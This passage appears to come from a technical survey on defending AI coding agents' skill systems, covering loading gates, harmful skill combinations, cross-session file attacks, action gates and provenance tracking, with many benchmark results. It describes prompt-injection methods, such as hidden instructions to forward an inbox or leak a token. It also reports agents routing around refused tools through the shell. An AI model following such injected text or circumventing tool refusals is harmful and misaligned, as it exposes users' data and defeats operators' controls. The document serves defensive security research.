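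A model can safely help with admission if it can only reject skills, not admit them. The harness first applies its fixed rules on signatures and permissions, then lets the second model reject skills that passed. An attacker who fools the model still can't get a skill admitted that the fixed rules would block. However, the model will reject some good skills, and an attacker could use hostile text to try to cause such rejections.

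### The October 2026 audit

*Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems. Li, Huang and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in current agents. They found that 65 were missing and judged that 26 existed but were not reliably enforced. Only 11 worked essentially as they do in an operating system. Skill signatures are among the missing protections.

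They also judged eleven kinds of defence against Anderson's requirements:

| Defence | Agent can't avoid it | Agent can't tamper with it | Policy can be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text for the model | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
| Training to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
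| Tracking where data came from, or separate models for untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a dedicated constraint language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring that predicts violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every defence that works through the model's input fails against tampering, because the text it is meant to control is in the same input. Defences outside the model do much better, although Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that placing a check there is necessary but not sufficient.

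One reason is that an outside check protects only the path it covers. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder even when permission prompts are off. The researchers gave the agent a task that required such a write, with no attacker involved. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell instead, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Codex's default mode avoids this problem with a sandbox that the operating system enforces on the whole process.

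The other reason is that a model used as a monitor reads text the agent controls, as both action reviewers do. A loading gate can fail for either reason, because it guards the loading tool but not the shell or because it relies on a model whose input the agent helped write.

The table's "yes" entries for hooks describe what a hook can achieve on the calls it covers, not whether a particular team has covered every call. The grades come from an analysis of each design, and the study reports no attack success rates. Its experiments covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms and used one model without a person present. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level.

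The evidence for the two gaps is firmer than the evidence for the overall counts. One working example is enough to show that a route around a check exists, but "missing" means only that the researchers found no counterpart. They put signatures and permission lists for skills in their lowest priority group. However, they ranked problems by how many missing or altered mechanisms each one covers, so the ranking is a poor guide to how much damage a missing signature could do.

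### What the November 2026 proofs assume

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces part of this reasoning with machine-checked proofs. The paper covers agents in which a trusted program fixes the plan before the model reads any untrusted text. The model fills in steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call.

Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An attacker can tell two secrets apart if the same input produces different observable results depending on which secret the agent holds. An agent is relatively secure if the attacker could also tell apart any secrets it reveals by using the reference agent, possibly with a different input. Suppose the plan sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that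 makes the agent send the calendar reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't learn by asking for a meeting. If the injection also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because the reference agent never sends one.

The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure for every plan if the first untrusted read causes the monitor to permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it, the reference agent waits, and the attacker sees no difference between the two runs.

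This proof requires the monitor to start denying calls no later than the moment untrusted text can influence the model. Dongol gives an example in which the plan withdraws the sending tool only after the agent reads an email, so an injection can use the tool in between. In another example, the agent gets the tool back for its next task while the old email is still in the context, which also allows a leak. A loading gate must likewise decide before the harness lists the skill or runs its commands.

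The theorem assumes that each injection is limited to one call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model that tries something else after a refusal, as Gemini CLI's model did when its file tool refused. The theorem covers what the attacker can learn from the content and order of messages, but not from their timing or, in general, their number.

Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent. The last column below compares them with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, using Anthropic's documentation and the experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues:

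| Assumption | Requirement | Common coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter steps | Not met, since the model chooses the calls |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, one request at a time | Partly met, since some checks cover one tool and not another |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | Partly met, since descriptions and memory files load without a request from the model |
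| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect the attacker can see | Depends on the deployment |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Depends on the deployment |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Not met by default, since agents reload notes from earlier sessions |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources of trusted input | Fails if the agent treats a stranger's project files as trusted |

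Dongol names one harness that meets two of these assumptions. AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, checks every call and fetch before executing it, which gives it complete mediation and mediated reads. A fairly ordinary design is therefore enough for those two. But the proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses every call, including most coding agents, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

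The proofs also concern information leaks. The meeting-notes text could lead the model to release software without the release check, without any secret reaching the attacker, and the theorem doesn't apply to that case. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them all, so the deductions are less in doubt than whether the definitions and assumptions fit a given product.

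For skills, the most useful lesson is probably to fix in advance which ones load, as Metere's frozen set does, even if the rest of the session doesn't follow a fixed plan. The theorem still wouldn't cover the agent, but hostile text would have no later loading decision to influence.

### The scope of the conclusion

The four premises protect against admitting a skill that should fail the gate's test, but they don't ensure that a good skill gets loaded. If the meeting-notes text leads the model to treat verification as complete, the model may never request the verify skill, and the gate acts only on requests. The premises also don't cover the same instructions in an ordinary work file, which the agent may have to read to do its job. Finally, a gate that refused every skill would satisfy the conclusion, so a team has to measure separately whether the skills it needs still load.

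Most importantly, the conclusion covers only whether a skill is admitted, not what an admitted skill makes the model do. The harness supports some of that influence. In Claude Code, a skill's header can approve tools in advance, remove the tool for asking the user questions until the next message, and register hooks that keep running for the rest of the session. The rest of the influence comes from the skill's text. If a colleague had signed the meeting-notes skill in good faith, the gate could keep refusing charts, but the model could still read in the skill that all checks were complete and release the software without testing it.

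## Skills that pass the gate singly and cause harm together

A careful colleague could easily sign the meeting-notes skill. Its statement that all checks have been done looks pointless rather than dangerous, because taking notes requires no checks. The deploy skill would also pass, since it asks for a release check and the user's consent. The danger arises when the model reads both texts in one context, but the gate's decision, admit(*s*, *r*, *k*), takes only one skill as input.

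Suppose a team forbids any skill that can both read files and send data over the network, since such a skill could leak a file. Skill A can only read files and skill B can only send data, so each passes. An agent that has loaded both can do both, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, use this example to argue that a gate should judge all the installed skills together. A stricter test of single skills would have to refuse every skill that could supply half of a forbidden combination. Of the 1,520 skills they analysed, 70.5% appeared to have outgoing network access, so such a test would refuse most of the registry.

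### Capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) names three ways harmless skills can combine to produce a harmful result.

In *capability flow*, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. A read-only audit skill might list sensitive folders, and an access manager might loosen the permissions on any folder it is given. The audit skill changes nothing itself, and the access manager has no target until the model passes it one.

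In *trust transfer*, an assessment from one skill makes a later action look safe. For example, the model might take text from the meeting-notes skill as proof that the software passed its release check, and so release it without running the check.

In *authorization confusion*, the model treats advice or a finding as permission. For example, it may reason that software is cleared to go out because it passed its release check, and so not ask for the user's consent, which deploy requires. This is an error even if the report that the software passed is true.

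In Xie and colleagues' study, a skill produces the assessments as outputs during the task, whereas the meeting-notes skill in the example makes its claim in its instructions. Both reach the model as text in its context.

The study expresses the risk of a sequence of skills as *a* × *q*, where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and *q* is the probability of harm if it does. Trust transfer can raise both, because an endorsement makes the model more likely to continue and less likely to examine the next step.

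### Results by mechanism

Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench, a benchmark with one part for each mechanism. All actions take place in a simulated environment, and an attack counts as successful only if something in that environment changes.

The capability-flow part tests 150 pairs of skills, giving the agent neither skill, one of them, or both, with five trials per condition. A trial succeeds only if the second skill acts on the same target that the first one found. For trust transfer, the agent decides 401 times whether to install a harmful skill, with and without an endorsement from a security-review skill. For authorization confusion, the agent decides on 118 risky requests in fields such as finance and privacy. The context is either unrelated to the request or contains another skill's strongly worded advice, but not formal approval.

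| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Harmful installation, endorsed | Risky approval, unrelated context | Risky approval, strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | not tested | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
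| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100% | 19.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | not tested | 26.9% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | not tested | not tested | 47.3% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | not tested | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | not tested | 20.1% | 52.9% |
| Average | 33.6% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 34.0% |

When only one skill of the pair was present, no model exceeded 1.7% on capability flow. Without an endorsement, Gemini installed the harmful skill in 5.5% of trials, and the other four models never did.

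A model's resistance to one mechanism is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow attack when the task was neutrally worded, but it installed the harmful skill all 401 times when another skill had endorsed it. This fits the finding by Jin and colleagues that agents are more cautious about runnable code than about statements in their context. Relying on a security review can be reasonable, so the result mainly shows how much weight models give to an endorsement.

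A loading gate run by the harness would still block these installations if the harmful skill failed its test. The release in the running example isn't an installation, so the gate wouldn't block it.

The evidence for authorization confusion is weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 71.8% increase in risky approvals, a relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0% when the agent gets a related task description instead of an unrelated one. No other skill had produced output in that condition, so the rise is not an effect of combining skills. On 52 cases that met a stricter standard, plain findings from another skill raised risky approvals only from 14.6% to 18.4%. Strong advice raised them to 39.6%, but a related task description alone raised them to 35.1%, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the advice.

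### Whose permissions apply to a tool call

A harness could try to keep loaded skills from pooling their permissions by limiting each skill to those in its own manifest. It would then have to determine which skill led to each tool call, but a tool call doesn't identify the text that prompted it. Asking the model wouldn't be reliable, because hostile text in the context could influence the answer.

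Metere's rule applies the permissions of the skill that is "the active context". It doesn't specify whose permissions apply when several skills are loaded, which is normal in a day-long session. The obvious reading is that the permissions of the skill in use apply. Suppose the deploy skill is at the tested level and may send files to the team's servers, while the meeting-notes skill is unverified and may write only to the notes folder. The model is following deploy, with the meeting-notes text still in its context. If that text leads the model to send the wrong file to one of those servers, the harness checks the call against deploy's manifest and allows it, perhaps without asking the user, since deploy is at the tested level.

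Norm Hardy described the same kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to change that file but the user didn't, and the operating system had no way to detect that the compiler was using its own permission to carry out the user's choice.

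A model working under deploy's permissions is like the compiler, and the meeting-notes text is like the user. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would never use its own permission for the user's file. That requires the program to keep the two sources of authority apart, but a model reads everything in one context. Wang and colleagues mention a design that comes closer, in which each piece of data carries limits on its use that can only tighten as the data passes from tool to tool.

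Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, found a confused deputy problem involving two published skills. One monitors news feeds and prints new items into the agent's context. The other diagnoses login problems and has access to an account token. An attacker who published an item in a feed could lead the agent to send the token to the attacker's server. Separate scans of the two skills had reported nothing.

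### Three remedies and their costs

The harness can avoid the attribution problem by applying the lowest verification level of any skill in the context to all of them. While the meeting-notes text is in the context, deploy also counts as unverified, and the user has to approve more of its actions. The harness could also limit permissions to those that every loaded skill has. Deploy would then be unable to release anything, since meeting-notes may only write notes.

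This remedy restricts more sessions as the number of skills grows. If nine out of ten skills are verified and a session loads ten at random, the chance that all ten are verified is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Skill descriptions can also carry hostile text, so the rule should count every listed skill, including those that aren't loaded. With 50 skills listed, the chance that all are verified falls to about 0.5%, and nearly every session would run at the lowest level. The level also has to stay low after compaction, because a summary can repeat what a skill claimed.

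Starting a fresh context for each skill removes the meeting-notes text before the model opens the deploy skill. It also removes the user's earlier instructions and the morning's results, so someone has to carry over what is still needed. If the agent writes the handover, it can copy the false claim into it. Some tasks also need two skills at once, such as making a presentation that follows a company's style guide.

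The remaining option is to run each skill in a separate agent that returns only a result, as Claude Code's subagents can do. If the harness gives that agent only the skill's own permissions, every call the agent makes comes from that skill, which solves the attribution problem. This requires extra model calls, and the agent hasn't seen the user's conversation. It suits a skill that does one job and finishes, but not one meant to guide the whole session.

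A separate agent's result still enters the main context as text. In SCR-Bench, the endorsement that led models to install harmful skills was the output of another skill, so running that skill in a separate agent wouldn't have been enough to keep the endorsement out. The harness would also have to restrict what a separate agent may return. If the notes agent can return only the location of a finished file, it has little room to include a claim about release checks, though the file may still contain one.

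Isolation with a restricted result seems the best choice for meeting-notes because its task and output are clear. The lowest-level rule is more useful as a fallback for skills that have to share a context.

### How many installed sets are risky

Three studies looked for risky combinations among published skills, and their results differ enormously:

| Study | Skills examined | Result | What counts as a risk |
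|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 651 that passed alone, out of 1,520 | 22.3% of pairs flagged, about 4% after correction | Two skills together have a forbidden combination of capabilities |
| Li, Fu and colleagues | 13,598 that the registry labelled clean | 612 chains | One skill's output can lead the agent to a dangerous action through another |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,587 from popular GitHub repositories | 2 findings | A weakness in a combination, demonstrated with a working attack |

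Wang and colleagues used a scanner to search the text and code of 651 skills for signs of eight capabilities, then checked every pair of skills against ten forbidden combinations. The scanner flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 pairs. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches. After weighting by how common each combination was, only an estimated 18.2% of the flagged pairs were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The scanner often counted a passing mention of a capability as the capability itself. The 18.2% estimate is also uncertain because it depends on one reviewer who had already seen the models' verdicts.

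*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Its tool, KnotScryer, connects two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and supply the second one's input, the data types match, and the skills' files contain evidence for the connection. It then searches for routes by which private data could leave the machine or a stranger's text could trigger a dangerous action. The researchers tried all 612 chains with three models in three harnesses, placing hostile text in content that the first skill would read. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked within two attempts.

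In 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%), Cisco's scanner had labelled every skill safe. Nearly all the others included at least one skill it had flagged. A flag alone is weak evidence, because the scanner also flagged more than a third of the harmless skills in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues.

It is less clear how much the combination itself contributes. In a case study by Li, Fu and colleagues, an agent with one skill for reading email and another for sending it forwarded confidential contract details after reading a phishing message. When the researchers removed the sending skill, the agent refused. Wang and colleagues got a different result when they explicitly asked six models to download and run a script. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that had the required capabilities. These models had no tools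 and only wrote replies. In the email case, by contrast, the user had asked only for help with the inbox. Combining skills probably matters most when the user hasn't asked for the harmful action and the agent has to arrive at it on its own.

### Checking a set before installation

A set of 50 skills contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Ji and colleagues needed 153 seconds to test one skill in a sandbox. If each combination took as long, testing all the pairs would take about 52 hours and all the triples about 35 days. When a user adds one skill to 49 that the gate has tested, the gate has 49 new pairs and 1,176 new triples to test. These counts ignore order, which can matter because one skill's output can become another's input.

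Wang and colleagues propose a check that avoids this problem by combining the capabilities of all the installed skills. When the user installs a skill, the check looks for forbidden combinations that the new skill would complete. If it finds one, it blocks the installation when the combination is critical and otherwise warns the user. The check takes less than a millisecond and covers groups of any size. However, it uses the same capability labels as the study, so most of its alarms would probably be false.

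The check also stops warning about a forbidden combination once the set contains it. If a user already has one skill that reads files and one that sends data, adding more of either triggers no new warning about that combination. Many real sets would reach this point after a few installations, since 57% of the skills in the study contained a forbidden combination on their own. A second mode still lists every risky pair that a new skill forms, but leaves the user to judge them.

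The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues searches for actual connections between skills, such as a file that one writes and another runs. A language model can suggest further connections from the skills' instructions, and a second model call rejects those without quoted evidence. The researchers tested it on 668 risky sets adapted from SCR-Bench and 657 harmless ones, and compared it with SkillsGuard, a scanner from another research group:

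| Method | Risky sets detected | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 (99.6%) | 9 (1.4%) |
| SkillsGuard, text patterns | 551 (82.5%) | 71 (10.8%) |
| SkillsGuard, model rates risk as high | 499 (74.7%) | 56 (8.5%) |
| SkillsGuard, model also flags "needs review" | 663 (99.3%) | 214 (32.6%) |
| Language model reading the whole set | 657 (98.4%) | 362 (55.1%) |

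A model that reads all the skills together flags more than half of the harmless sets, so the search for connections helps. The scanner's figures may overstate its accuracy, because two of its seven rules closely match mechanisms that the benchmark tests. In a separate experiment with five runs, it detected 95.4% of the risky sets and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. Even a 1.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 17 false alarms if an operator scanned all 1,225 pairs separately. The scanner can assess a large set in one pass, but the benchmark doesn't show how often it would be wrong on one.

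KnotScryer raises few alarms but misses many combinations. Among 1,062 popular skills, it reported 13 chains, and all 13 worked in at least one harness. A simpler method that matched risk labels produced 829,462 candidates. Li, Fu and colleagues tested 500 of those with one model, and between 1.6% and 40.8% worked, depending on the harness. Even at the lowest rate, about 13,000 of the candidates would work, a thousand times as many as KnotScryer found. The researchers say they can't measure how many chains the tool misses.

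None of these checks seems likely to catch the false statement in meeting-notes. The capability check might flag the pair because one skill writes files and the other starts programs, but it would do so even without the false statement. KnotScryer follows what skills output, not the claims in their instructions. The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues reads instructions, but it accepts a finding only if the second skill relies on the first one's claim, and deploy doesn't, since it tells the model to run the release check. The model would make the mistake, and a scanner that reads only the skills can't detect it.

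### Influence through work files

A fresh context removes the conversation but leaves the files from earlier work. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (October 2026), Liao, Pan and colleagues measured how far such files can carry an attack. Their benchmark has 270 cases built from 30 ordinary tasks, each split over two sessions. Between sessions, the harness deletes the conversation and keeps the files. For example, the agent might summarise customer records in the first session and submit the summary in the second.

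The attacker controls one skill in each session. The first skill leads the agent to put something harmful into a work file, and the second leads it to use what the file contains. The deploy skill in the running example isn't written to help an attacker, so these attack success rates are probably higher than they would be there.

| What the file carries | Harm occurred | Harm occurred through the file |
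|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the later session | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Data the later task may not use | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| False information that the agent takes as fact | 68.3% | 61.0% |

These averages cover seven models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The false information cases are the most similar to the meeting-notes claim. In one case, the first skill led the agent to record customer problems as resolved when only a workaround existed, and in the second session the agent wrote a help page telling customers that the problems were fixed. In the same way, an agent could write in the morning's notes that the release check had passed, and an agent in a new session could read this the next day without loading the meeting-notes skill.

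In 53% of runs the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so users would often have noticed nothing. Attacks through files succeeded in all ten file formats tested, including spreadsheets and databases, so a filter that looks for instructions in text documents would miss many of them.

Liao and colleagues built a defence called SkillRelayGuard. At the end of a session, a language model works out which skills influenced which files, and ordinary software confirms that the evidence the model cites exists. The software stores these records where the agent can't change them. When a later agent reads one of the files, it also learns which skills influenced the file and that requests in the file don't extend what the user has authorised. Before certain actions, such as a submission, a separate model compares the request with the user's task and the original materials and gives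 advice, which the agent must wait for but may ignore.

Across three combinations of model and harness, the attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the share of completed user tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. Most of the benefit came from the review before the action. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attacks succeeded 77.4% of the time without a defence and 73.3% when the agent was only told where the file came from. Review alone reduced this to 25.9%, and both together to 17.4%. Knowing a file's origin evidently did little to make the model doubt its contents. For the deploy skill, a comparable review would check the test system's own record instead of judging whether the notes seem trustworthy.

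The defence added about 92 seconds per case, or 40% of the total running time. Every test case contained an attack, so the results don't measure how often the reviewer would object to harmless work. GPT-5.4 was both the reviewer and the judge of whether attacks had succeeded, which could make the defence look better than it is.

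## Checks on each action the agent takes

An action gate runs just before an action, as SkillRelayGuard's reviewer does, but the gate's decision is binding. The model proposes a tool call, the harness works out what effect the call would have, and a fixed rule allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person. The rule does not depend on why the model proposed the call, so it can stop a harmful action whether the hostile text was in a skill's description, a skill that a colleague signed in good faith or a file from an earlier session.

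### From a tool call to a capability

Products name their tools differently, so a rule written for one product's tool is hard to reuse in another. In Metere's design, the source of the charts skill's seven loading steps, the harness first translates each call into a capability. A call to save today's notes becomes "change files under the notes folder", and a call to send a chat message becomes "publish to this chat channel". The harness then checks whether the skill's manifest lists the capability.

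The translation is simple when a tool has one effect and its arguments name the target. A shell command is harder to translate because one line can read a file, send a copy elsewhere and delete the original. A script can do all three even if the command that starts it mentions none of them. If the gate treats the call only as starting a program, it has no rule for what the program does next. An operating-system sandbox can block some of those later actions because it restricts the program itself.

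The harness also has to pick the right manifest, but when several skills share a context, it often can't determine which one led to the call.

### Metere's rules by verification level

The skill's verification level decides how much the gate lets through without a question:

| Level | Effect the harness can undo | Permanent effect listed in the manifest | Permanent effect not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
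| Unverified | Runs | A person decides | A person decides |
| Declared | Runs | Runs, with a log entry | A person may have to decide |
| Tested | Runs | Runs, with a log entry | A person may have to decide |
| Formal | Runs | Runs, with a log entry | A person may have to decide |

For tested and formal skills, the harness also compares its log with the actual changes during the session and aborts the session if they disagree. The operator can replace the person with a written policy that the model can't reach, with a remote service, or with a rule that refuses everything. The same rules apply to every call at a given level, and Metere forbids any switch that turns the gate off. Claude Code's bypass mode is close to such a switch.

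Metere lets verified skills skip the approval questions because of approval fatigue, people's tendency to approve everything when asked too often. But nearly all of the reduction in questions comes from moving a skill from unverified to declared. A declared skill depends on one signer's reading of its files, yet its listed effects run as freely as those of a formally proven skill. An attacker who can get a hostile skill past one tired reviewer therefore has little need to reach the higher levels.

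The table follows Metere's description of the gate, which conflicts with other parts of the paper. The threat model requires the harness to refuse any call that needs an undeclared capability, and the section on capabilities repeats this without exceptions. The gate rules instead refer undeclared permanent effects for a decision and allow any effect the harness can undo, apparently even if the manifest doesn't list it.

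A builder has to choose whether the check refuses an unlisted action or refers it to a person. Refusing means hostile text has no person to mislead, but a legitimate skill stops working whenever its author forgot to list something it needs. Referring the action keeps the skill working, but the outcome then depends on someone who may know only what the model has told them.

### Reversible and irreversible effects

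Metere calls an effect reversible if the harness can use a recent copy of the affected object to restore it without anyone else's help. Changing a file through the harness's own buffer qualifies, and so does a database transaction that the harness can roll back. Sending an email, posting in public and deleting a file from a remote store don't qualify. Releasing a new version of a website doesn't either, because visitors may already have used the new version before the team restores the old one.

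The harness classifies a call's effects as reversible or irreversible by the call's route. A file change counts as reversible if it passes through the buffer and irreversible if a script makes it directly. This avoids the difficult task of working out reversibility from a program's behaviour, but a skill that works through scripts will cause many more questions than one that uses the harness's file tool.

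A reversible effect can still do harm, because nobody will restore the old copy until someone notices a problem. If the agent wrongly writes in the morning's notes that the release check has passed, the gate rules class this as an ordinary file change, and it runs without a question at every verification level. Dividing effects into reversible and irreversible works well when the damage is obvious and confined to one object, such as an overwritten document. It works poorly for false information that other work will build on.

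### SkillGuard's permissions

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gate in *SkillGuard* and test it against hostile skills. They borrowed the idea from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. A skill's manifest lists permissions for resources such as files, source code, web access, secrets and scheduled jobs. Each entry is set to allow, confirm with the user, or deny, and can be limited, for example to files in the current project. Those limits still apply if the user approves an action for the rest of the session.

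SkillGuard runs through the hooks that agents already offer, so it needs no change to the agent. For shell commands, it also has a separate model read the command and any project scripts it refers to, then list the permissions they would need. The software then compares that list with the policy. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. This step catches scripts that do more than their names suggest, but it again relies on a model reading text the attacker may have written, so a script that misleads the model about its effects could pass.

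The vocabulary seems broad enough. In a sample of 1,260 published skills, the researchers found 1,408 references to things a permission should protect, and the scheme had a category for all but one. They left out 476 skills that contained no explicit instruction to act on anything of this kind.

For the security test, they took 50 cases from Skill-Inject, the benchmark of hostile lines in working skills, and ran each with and without SkillGuard. Each cell gives the rate without SkillGuard, then with it:

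| Agent and model | Contextual attacks succeeded | Plainly harmful attacks succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, which is useful, but about half still succeeded. The Claude Code row is weak evidence because it compares only two successes with one and three with two. Codex completed about a fifth fewer tasks, probably because the manifests omitted permissions it needed. Like Metere, Pan and colleagues say in one place that the system asks the user about undeclared permissions and in another that it refuses them. The test used refusal, so the drop in Codex's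 completed tasks shows how much refusal can interfere with an agent's work.

The test may understate the protection in one way and overstate it in another. The software approved every confirmation for a declared permission, and Pan and colleagues reasonably point out that a real user might have refused some. But the researchers wrote each manifest from the clean version of the skill, without the hostile line, whereas an attacker who also writes the manifest can declare network access. If somebody adds the line after a trusted colleague has signed the skill, the signature check at loading already rejects the skill. The results therefore apply best when a colleague wrote an accurate manifest for the skill's purpose but missed one hostile sentence in its text.

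The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill needed anyway. In one case, an email skill contained a hostile instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address for "monitoring". The manifest already allowed the skill to send email, so the gate didn't block it. Another attack used an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same file permissions as any other edit. Pan and colleagues suggest also listing the permitted web addresses, which would help when the data goes to an unfamiliar server but not with the altered document.

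The gate also increased token use by about 25% on average. Its effect on running time varied because Claude Code tended to stop after a refusal and finished 43% sooner, while Codex tried to find a workaround and took almost twice as long.

### Following where data came from

A permission to send email applies equally to an address the user typed and one that a stranger put in a document. Several designs distinguish the two by tracking where data came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and is the source of the figures for CaMeL and FIDES below.

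CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone. If the user asks the agent to email the meeting notes to everyone who attended, the plan is to read the notes, extract the names, look up the addresses and send the notes. An ordinary software interpreter carries out these steps. Text in the notes can supply a wrong name, but it can't add a step that deletes a folder, because the plan was complete before anything read the notes. Each value also carries a tag that records its origin and who may see it, and the interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

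Within its threat model, CaMeL allowed no successful injection on AgentDojo and completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It used nearly three times as many tokens. Its developers showed that secrets can still leak indirectly, for instance through whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL also does not try to prevent misleading text. If the notes contain a false statement, a summary may repeat it to the user.

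FIDES, by Costa and colleagues (2025), attaches two labels to data, one for how far to trust it and one for how secret it is. The labels pass from each piece of data to whatever the agent derives from it. Before a tool call, software checks the labels against a policy, so that untrusted data can't trigger a sensitive action and secret data can't go to the wrong recipient. This guarantee depends on the initial labels being correct, and the deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure for how much FIDES reduces the number of tasks agents complete.

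Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules, such as which recipients an email may have, and doesn't track origins. Ordinary software does the checking, but a model writes the rules for each task and can revise them as the work proceeds. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. It can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent's tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require builders to rebuild the agent or replace its planner. Progent guarantees only that calls follow the rules, so a rule that is too permissive can let harmful calls through. The independent test by Narisetty and colleagues, described below, found that agents completed considerably fewer tasks with Progent.

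### A skill is supposed to shape the plan

These designs fit documents and emails better than skills. When the user says "release the new version", the steps come almost entirely from the deploy skill. If CaMeL treats the skill as untrusted data, the plan can't follow those steps. But if it trusts the skill, any hostile sentence in it can also shape the plan, and the guarantee no longer protects against the skill's author.

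With a skill, a stranger's text influences the agent's whole sequence of actions. Narisetty and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem for ordinary data. If a user asks the agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar, the task can succeed only if the sender's text influences an action. The only remedy they take from existing designs is to ask the user, and they consider it an open question which tasks of this kind can be made safe.

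The most practical compromise is probably to decide separately for each skill whether it can shape the plan. The loading gate already records who vouched for each skill, and the harness could use that record as the skill's starting label. Deploy, which the team wrote and signed, could shape the plan, while meeting-notes would run in a separate agent. However, any mistake at the gate would carry over, because a signer who trusts a hostile skill gives its author control over the plan.

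A team can go further and turn a procedure that rarely changes into a program. If the program runs the release check before it releases anything, the model doesn't have to remember to do it. The skill then only needs to contain advice on matters that need judgement, such as how to write the release notes. The team loses much of the flexibility that made a written skill attractive, though that may not matter much for a release procedure.

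### Monitors compared with in-prompt defences

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested prompt-based defences and action gates on the same 13 tasks with 12 tools. None of the tasks involved a skill, and the hostile text arrived in web pages, files, emails and database results. A separate program scored each attack by its actual effects, without input from the defences.

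The first of the three in-prompt defences was a warning. The second added marks around untrusted text, and the third combined those marks with a model that checks for injections. The four action gates, called monitors in the paper, were each stricter than the one before. An allow-list checks only which tool the agent calls. Simple argument checks also cover the call's target, and hardened ones recognise the same target when an attacker writes it differently. The task-bound monitor permits only the calls that the user's request needs and restricts where confidential data may go.

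The researchers ran two real models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with 156 attack runs for each defence:

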